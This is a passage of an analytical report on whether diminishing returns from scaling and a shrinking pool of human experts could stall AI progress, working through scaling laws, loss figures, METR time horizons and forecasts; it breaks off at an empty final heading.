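# Whether diminishing returns in AI scaling and declining human expertise could stall AI progress

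## What would count as a stall in AI progress

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language and code from large amounts of text. In 2019 the best of these models could finish software tasks that take a person a few seconds. By 2025 they could finish tasks that take a person about two and a half hours, though only half of the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers got most of these gains by training models with more computing power and data, while skilled people kept improving the methods.

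A stall is a large and lasting slowdown, or even a complete halt, in the growth of what AI systems can do. Some observers expect one because adding computing power seems to improve AI systems less than it used to. Others worry that AI is removing the jobs in which people become experts, and that AI development will later lack the experts it needs. Judging whether either problem could cause a stall requires knowing how developers make a model and what resources they use up.

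### How developers build and run a model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers gather trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then begin pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in any particular job.

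Developers track pretraining by its loss, the average error of the model's predictions on text that they kept out of training. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published some of the company's internal loss values, which he called log-perplexity, measured on its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki dates the models' first groundbreaking results on open mathematical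 problems to the switch to the 0.76 model, although these improvements in prediction look modest.

Developers use computing power, or compute, to reduce a model's loss during training. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A bigger model needs more operations for every token, so the compute required rises with the size of the model and the amount of text. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite.

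Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. They may train the model on worked examples from a field such as radiology. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For conversation, the score usually derives from human preferences. For mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the score by checking an answer or running a test, which developers call a verifiable reward. Even when scoring is automatic, people still choose the tasks, design the rewards and plan the training. This work is labour-intensive, as The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* points out.

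Finally, there is inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses when given a task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers, and longer chains tend to give better answers on hard problems. The user or developer pays for this computing power each time the model is used. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training, where a developer lets a model think at length and then trains on what it produced. Spending on inference during training can lead to lasting improvements in the model's weights.

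AI can keep progressing when one stage of training plateaus, because the stages are distinct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits the progress of that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. Pachocki describes the later stages as mostly drawing out latent abilities that pretraining creates. If he is right, a lasting plateau in pretraining would eventually limit gains from those stages too. That limit would not apply if RL can build abilities that the base model lacked. Pachocki grants that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss, so loss alone is not enough to tell whether AI has stalled.

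### What progress uses up

The inputs to AI progress are usually listed as compute, data and methods. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. This algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly threefold a year, although the evidence is consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold.

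Gains in compute and in the efficiency of methods multiply, and their product is called effective compute. A developer with five times the compute and methods three times as efficient can do what would have taken fifteen times the compute a year earlier. Data fits less neatly into this measure, because a bigger model soon gains little without more text to learn from. Text that models generate themselves can fill part of the gap, especially where a program can check it.

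People belong on the list too. They wrote most of the text that models learn from. Researchers invent the methods, and evaluators judge outputs that no program can score, such as a legal strategy or a diagnosis. Arguments about "declining expertise" often treat these groups as one, although they have different careers. Researchers also need compute. Experiments and other research and development account for most of AI companies' compute spending, so a shortage of chips would slow the search for better methods as well as the training runs.

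### Three different things that people call a stall

People who say that AI is "hitting a wall" may mean that each additional unit of an input yields a smaller gain than the last (diminishing returns), that the inputs themselves are growing more slowly than before, or that there is a ceiling no amount of input can pass. Each claim requires different evidence. Diminishing returns get most of the attention, but of the three they are the weakest evidence that progress will slow.

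Suppose, as a toy example, that a model's score rises by one point whenever compute grows tenfold, which is roughly the pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Two developers each start with one unit of compute. One multiplies its compute by five every year, while the other adds four units every year.

| Year | Compute, fivefold growth | Gain in the year | Gain per added unit | Compute, four units added | Gain in the year |
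|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 9 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.70 | 0.007 | 13 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.70 | 0.0014 | 17 | 0.12 |

Both developers face the same diminishing returns. The one whose compute grows fivefold each year still gains 0.70 points a year, even though the gain per unit falls to less than a hundredth of its starting value. The other developer's progress slows quickly. Diminishing returns of this kind have been normal in the field, and progress can stay steady despite them as long as inputs grow exponentially. But the first developer needs 500 new units of compute in the fourth year for the same gain that took four in the first.

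Slower growth of the inputs is therefore where a stall could most easily begin. It comes in degrees. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, expected the growth of training compute for reasoning models to level off at about fourfold a year, as TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* reports. In the toy example, a drop from fivefold to fourfold growth cuts the yearly gain from 0.70 to 0.60 points, which nobody would call a stall. A drop to 1.5-fold growth cuts it to 0.18, which most people would. The cause might be physical, or it might be that investors lose patience. (A pause that developers choose for safety reasons would also slow the inputs, but it says nothing about what more input could achieve.)

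A ceiling would be different, since no amount of spending could get past it. Loss has a floor, because a text can often continue in several ways and no model can predict every next word. OpenAI does not know where that floor lies for its own data. Pachocki expects progress on loss to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. He gives no measurements to support this, but a floor under prediction error need not be a ceiling on what a system can do. A ceiling on ability would have to come from something else, such as learning methods that can only recombine what people already know.

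The three can look alike on a chart of scores against time. Plotting scores against the logarithm of compute helps distinguish them. If the line stays straight but the points get further apart in time, inputs are growing more slowly. If the line flattens, either the method or the test is nearing its limit. A test nears its limit when models already answer, say, 98% of the questions and cannot improve their scores much. Low profits can also be mistaken for a stall. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel of a November 2026 Stanford study as writing that AI "is not yet paying its way". That finding concerns economic returns, and it bears on capability only if disappointed investors stop paying for compute.

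How large a slowdown counts as a stall is a matter of judgement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes possible markers in its scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Under "progress stalls", systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need substantial human help. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. Under "progress slows", systems become useful assistants with working memories but still cannot robustly learn new skills. Progress continues at a lower rate, as antibiotic discovery did after its golden age. If progress instead continues at its current pace, systems complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. Both slower scenarios would count as a stall here, at least if the slowing were large. The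 OECD has them begin after 2025, and the steep fall in loss that OpenAI reports for 2026 is already hard to reconcile with a plateau that early.

### The argument that joins scaling to expertise

Stanford's AI100 study asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI every five years. The latest panel found that there is too little new high-quality data for scaling and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to rest on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. People would still have to develop those algorithms. The panel did not forecast a stall. One of its takeaways, as listed in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that five more years at the current pace should bring just as many surprises.

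Ahmad Al-Dahle, chief technology officer of Airbnb, argues in a guest essay for VentureBeat that AI systems can keep improving at knowledge work only if they can reliably improve themselves or if capable people catch their errors. Self-improvement worked for the game of Go because the rules never change and every game ends in a clear win or loss. In law or medicine, the rules change, and it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. People are therefore still needed to evaluate the systems' work, but companies are first automating the junior jobs where people used to learn how to do this. In his view, written scoring guides do not solve the problem because they cover only what their writers knew to measure. He concedes that researchers may yet find a way to do without human judgement.

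The labour figures partly support him. In occupations where AI already does part of the work, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The article also mentions a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or hours.

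Weaker scaling and a shortage of experts are more worrying together than separately, because developers would come to depend on human ingenuity just as it became scarcer. If scaling weakened while good ideas stayed plentiful, better methods could take over, and if experts became scarce while scaling still worked, more spending on scaling could make up for the shortage. In terms of effective compute, the toy score rises by 1.18 points a year when compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold. That yearly gain would fall by 44% if only compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold, by 26% if only efficiency growth did, and by 70% if both did.

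For the argument to reach its conclusion, all of the following must hold:

1. Extra compute and data buy much less capability than before, in RL and longer reasoning as well as in pretraining.
2. Developers cannot make up for this by multiplying their inputs, because data, money, chips or power run short.
3. Progress then depends on new ideas, which current learning methods cannot produce by themselves.
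4. The people who can devise or judge such ideas become fewer, including in the specialities that AI development draws on.
5. The experts who remain, with AI tools to help them, cannot do the work of those who are missing.
6. AI systems do not take over enough of the research and the judging before the shortage arrives.

A chain this long is fragile. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 12% chance of holding. But a stall could happen without the whole chain. If investors withdrew, growth in compute would drop and progress would slow even if every expert stayed at work. Rejecting the combined argument therefore doesn't rule out a stall from simpler causes.

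A slowdown in scaling and a shortage of experts may also come at different times. Bengio and colleagues judge that inputs can technically keep growing exponentially until around 2030, but find it much harder to say what happens afterwards. A loss of experts would take longer to have an effect. If someone who is 22 in 2026 never gets a first job, the field won't be missing a 35-year-old researcher until 2039. The two shortages would therefore coincide only if scaling stayed weak well into the 2030s and AI had still not learned to do the missing researchers' work. Even then, the loss might go unnoticed. Al-Dahle thinks models trained on the work of a vanished field would keep scoring well on its benchmarks for another decade.

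## Whether progress has slowed so far

Twice since 2024, many observers have concluded that AI progress was stalling. Both times they had a real disappointment to point to, but the following year's models were much better.

### Earlier predictions of a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later he told a conference that pretraining in its current form would end, because there is only one internet to learn from.

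These claims were about pretraining, and for that stage they held up fairly well. As Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures, pretraining improved little until 2026. But developers had already started to train reasoning models with RL, and the gains came from that instead. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the leading systems' score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. Most of the improvement had not needed larger training runs. It was partly luck that another method was ready, and there may not be one the next time a method stops producing gains.

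The second disappointment was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that its benchmark gains over its predecessor were marginal and that many fans found it worse to talk to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured a larger improvement. LessWrong forum user tdo (2025) posted the figures in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. At an 80% success rate, the task length rose only from 20 to 25 minutes.

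One reader of that post took the 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which this figure reached about four hours by the end of 2025. He did not expect any model to reach that within the year. He was right about 2025, but the technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026.

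### Two ways of measuring overall progress

METR's measure, the time horizon, starts with people. METR asks people with suitable expertise to do a set of software and reasoning tasks, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

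H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two launch figures imply a β of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Task lengths are the times humans need, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on this set, and most of the new estimates fell within the error margins of the old ones (METR, 2026).

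The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many existing benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years before models reach its limit. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, such that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. This lets researchers compare two models that were never scored on the same test, if enough other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary, and GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's scale.

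The table compares the two measures, using ECI values from Epoch. The first three horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last, "about a work week", comes from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The rates of change are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Release | ECI | ECI points per year since the row above | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
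|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 10 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 | about 40 hours | 3.5 months |

Neither measure shows a slowdown, and both rose faster in the latest period than in the first. The last horizon comes from a newer set of tasks, so its doubling time is approximate, but The Information's own figure is similar, at 3.6 months.

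It is harder to say how much faster. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, neither "exponential growth" nor "hitting the wall" has a clear meaning. For example, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the same progress looks like a straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on the time horizon chart. This objection gives less support to the claim that AI has already stopped improving, because in that case the line would be flat on any reasonable scale.

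A more serious doubt is whether the progress has been broad. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools. Epoch attributes this to developers not having aimed their recent RL training at that kind of work. A slowdown in work that is hard to check could therefore be missing from both columns of the table.

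### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. When a model solves even some of the hardest tasks, METR has little basis for setting an upper limit.

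*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, covers public models and abilities that matter for AI research. The researchers added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

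Yet METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the rejection of every design, unless a model can clear the bar without producing useful designs. Still, models that improved this much in a year have not plateaued. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

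Measurement gets harder when tasks are long or open-ended. Each human attempt at a week-long task takes a week of an expert's time, and some attempts will fail. Open-ended tasks need people to grade the results, and graders can disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

Uncertainty in the human times affects METR's time horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, which had treated the average time of successful attempts as exact, ignored failed attempts, and relied on guesses where nobody succeeded. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every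 version, because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would change only if the error depended on task length. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

METR has also studied models that the public cannot use. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

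This is the best evidence against a near-term stall, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence. The speed-up is also much less obvious without the internal models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

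### Whether the charts describe real work

Naam published his objection on the same day as METR's update. He claims that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He does not claim that AI has stopped improving.

Naam's evidence comes from data that OpenAI and Google have released on how often AI agents succeed at their own staff's tasks. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then used the five-point rule to convert ECI scores into the 80% horizons that METR's benchmark would imply, and divided those horizons by the company figures. The ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, so the implied benchmark horizons must have been about nine hours and six hours.

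Part of this gap was expected, because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, a factor of three or four remains unexplained. The rule of thumb also adds some error, since Naam applies it to models newer than those it was fitted on.

METR never presented its horizons as a measure of ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that introduced them, warned that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR's researchers also listed ways their tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes at length in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight and mistakes seldom have serious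 consequences. A benchmark can be much easier than real work and still show whether models are improving, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that these flaws, together with a small and biased sample of human testers, mean we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart.

A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would also be weaker evidence of a stall than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months but improve just as quickly. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

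OpenAI's own data suggest that this is true of reliability but not of reach. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two bands of task length, which rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each band gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
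|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's benchmark but far from a stall. The 80% horizon barely changed. These estimates extend a curve well beyond the two bands it is based on, and small changes in the success rates would shift the 80% figures a lot. But they fit the common complaint that AI agents now sometimes complete impressive work and still fail at small tasks. Some failures at small tasks may have little to do with the model, for instance when a researcher's request was unclear. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some progress.

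The 80% figure matters most to anyone who needs AI to work unsupervised. If it stays flat for another year or two while the 50% figure keeps doubling, people will still have to check nearly everything, and the case for a stall in useful capability will be much stronger.

### Why two Stanford reports seem to disagree

Stanford published two large assessments of AI in 2026 that appear to conflict. The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, describes capabilities as "advancing quickly". Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3% in a year, and that agents solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. The AI100 panel, however, judged in November that scaling was running short of new data and that compute cost too much.

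The AI Index and the AI100 panel's report mostly address different questions. The AI Index measures what models have achieved, while the panel judged whether developers can keep using the same approach to building them. Scores can rise quickly even as that approach becomes unsustainable. Both reports start from the same investment boom. The AI Index records that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, to $581.7 billion, and Constantin reports that the panel considers such spending a strain on energy and water.

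They would disagree about facts only if the panel meant that shortages had already slowed the leading developers. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 is evidence against that, at least for a company with enough money to keep going. The panel's predecessors also made the opposite mistake. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by the panel's chair, says that insiders in the field in 2021 underestimated how far scaling would go.

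The AI Index is also a limited measure of progress, since most of its capability figures are benchmark scores. It does report slow progress in some areas. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, and models still struggle to tell the time.

### How likely forecasters think a stall is

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has said that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and that this could cause a financial crash. But he called stalling a minority scenario, as Landymore reports from an interview in The Guardian. In their October 2025 article, Bengio and colleagues saw reason to expect further progress, because developers had improved models so much without larger training runs that there were probably more clever techniques left to find.

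After METR's review of Anthropic, prominent forecasters grew even more doubtful that progress would stall. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. These people were already worried about fast progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a more varied group would be.

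Few people give a probability of a stall, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The essay relies on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. Counting from 2019, T = 7, so the trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The same formula gives a 42% chance that it ends within five years.

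By the essay's own account, it is unclear what this kind of distribution means for AI. The formula uses only the age of the trend and leaves out everything analysts know about the data, money and chips needed to continue it.

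## Diminishing returns in pretraining

Developers can predict the results of pretraining better than those of any later stage. Before paying for a large training run, they use formulas to estimate the model's final loss. The same formulas imply that each improvement costs more than the last, so both optimists and pessimists about AI progress cite them.

### The two main formulas

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and they found that loss fell smoothly as training compute grew:

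L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and the training method. This formula is a power law, and 0.05 is its scaling exponent. Loss also fell as a power law when models were made larger, with an exponent of 0.076, and when they were trained on more text, with an exponent of 0.095.

Doubling compute (C) multiplies the loss (L) by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, so every doubling cuts the loss by about 3.4%. A developer starting with one unit of compute needs one more unit for the first doubling and 512 more for the tenth. Dwyer (2026), in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, stresses that scale remains productive under such a law but that the penalty for dividing a budget badly keeps growing.

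How to divide the budget was the subject of the second formula. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for the best possible predictor. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

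Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text they used. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better than Gopher. The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

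The table starts from Chinchilla and increases compute in three tenfold steps. At each step, parameters and tokens both grow by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | |
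| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 | 0.036 |

Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute brings a reduction in loss about 30% smaller than the previous one. Returns diminish faster than in the toy example at the start of the report, where every tenfold increase brought the same gain. If a developer's compute grew fivefold a year, its yearly reduction in loss would shrink by about 22% each year. Its models' abilities would keep improving at a steady pace only if equal reductions in loss improved them by increasing amounts.

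The two exponents combine into one for compute. At the best split of a budget, a 1% increase in N or in D lowers the loss by the same amount, so aA/N^a = bB/D^b. The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and both fall in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the published values, ab/(a+b) is 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

The constants are reported more precisely than they are known. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the underlying data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got a higher floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. With their constants, the first three losses in the table become 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89. Less reducible loss remains under this fit, but halving it takes only about 50 times the compute. The constants also depend on the text and the tokenizer, the program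 that cuts text into tokens, so they are unlikely to fit another company's models exactly.

### What a small exponent costs

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that AI improved remarkably fast as developers scaled up their models, even though the scaling laws that encouraged them to do so show very poor returns. At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

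In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue that the returns from scaling are so poor that it is unsustainable, mainly because of the energy it needs. They put typical scaling exponents between 0.05 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the resources. They compare this with methods physicists use to solve equations on a computer. A common type of grid method has an exponent of 2 and needs only 1.4 times as many points to halve its error. Random sampling, with an exponent of 0.5, needs four times as many samples, which people in the field already consider slow.

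Critics have replied that the exponents look so small because Kaplan's original law has no floor, meaning it predicts that loss keeps falling toward zero. If the real curve levels off at a loss of 1.69, fitting such a law gives an exponent that is too low. Adding a floor to the formula raises the exponents for model size and data to around a third.

Succi and colleagues accept that loss has a floor but argue that scaling still has diminishing returns. They calculate a "running" exponent, the percentage by which total loss falls when resources grow by 1%. This number shrinks towards zero as a model approaches the floor, however large the exponent on the reducible part of the loss. They conclude that the low exponents are the ones that matter for very large models.

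The calculation is right, but it uses total loss when it should use reducible loss, the part developers can hope to improve. Chinchilla's total loss is 1.94, and 1.69 of that (87%) is a floor that even a perfect learner couldn't get below, so no amount of compute could halve the total. A running exponent near zero may therefore mean that a model has learned almost everything there was to learn. The exponent for reducible loss stays the same even as the running exponent for total loss falls.

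The paper also offers an explanation for why scaling exponents are small, taken from earlier work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways. A model could learn them by dividing the space of possibilities into small cells and fitting a simple linear rule inside each one. Making the cells half as wide cuts the squared error to a sixteenth but multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, so the exponent is 4/d. Succi and colleagues put d at about 100 for chatbots, which would give an exponent of only 0.04, and they expect rough, irregular data to make it smaller still. They conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1.

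That conclusion doesn't follow, because they introduce 4/d as a lower bound. A lower bound of 0.04 is consistent with the exponents of about 0.3 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for both model size and data.

The compute required is still very large, and whether developers can sustain it depends on how fast their resources grow. The next table shows how long halving would take at two growth rates from earlier in the report. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and effective compute, which also accounts for better methods, has grown about fifteenfold.

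| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss | Years at fivefold growth | Years at fifteenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Kaplan and colleagues, total loss) | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 (upper value in Succi and colleagues) | 1,024 times | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.154 (Chinchilla formula, reducible loss) | 90 times | 2.8 | 1.7 |

So a few years of growth can produce a ratio that sounds impossible. But developers can't keep this up for long, because a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today cannot soon spend $90 billion on one, and then $8 trillion. Cheaper chips and better methods have to supply much of the increase. Succi and colleagues are right that scaling cannot continue for many more halvings on spending alone, but their exponents don't show when it has to stop.

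### Whether size still matters

Sara Hooker, who used to run the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between compute and performance has become unreliable. Recent small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, because developers have found better data and better ways to train on it. Scaling laws also predict a model's loss far more reliably than its performance on a particular task.

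One of her examples is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which beat the older Falcon model with 180 billion parameters. Llama 3 is 22 times smaller, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 therefore took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Much of the apparent decline of scaling is thus a shift from larger models to longer training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Meta trained for much longer than their formula advises, partly because a small model is cheaper to run.

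The remaining factor of five is still impressive for two models released less than a year apart. Dwyer's review collects similar results, such as evidence that selecting training data carefully can improve a model more than adding data does. Scale remains useful, though, because a developer that learns to train a small model well can usually apply the same lesson to a large one. This lowers the whole curve, but the law still holds along the new one, with the same diminishing returns.

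If Hooker is right that improved methods contribute a growing share of AI progress, further progress will depend more on the researchers who invent those methods and less on companies' construction budgets. A shortage of skilled people would then be a greater threat to progress, and a shortage of chips a smaller one.

### What would be bad news

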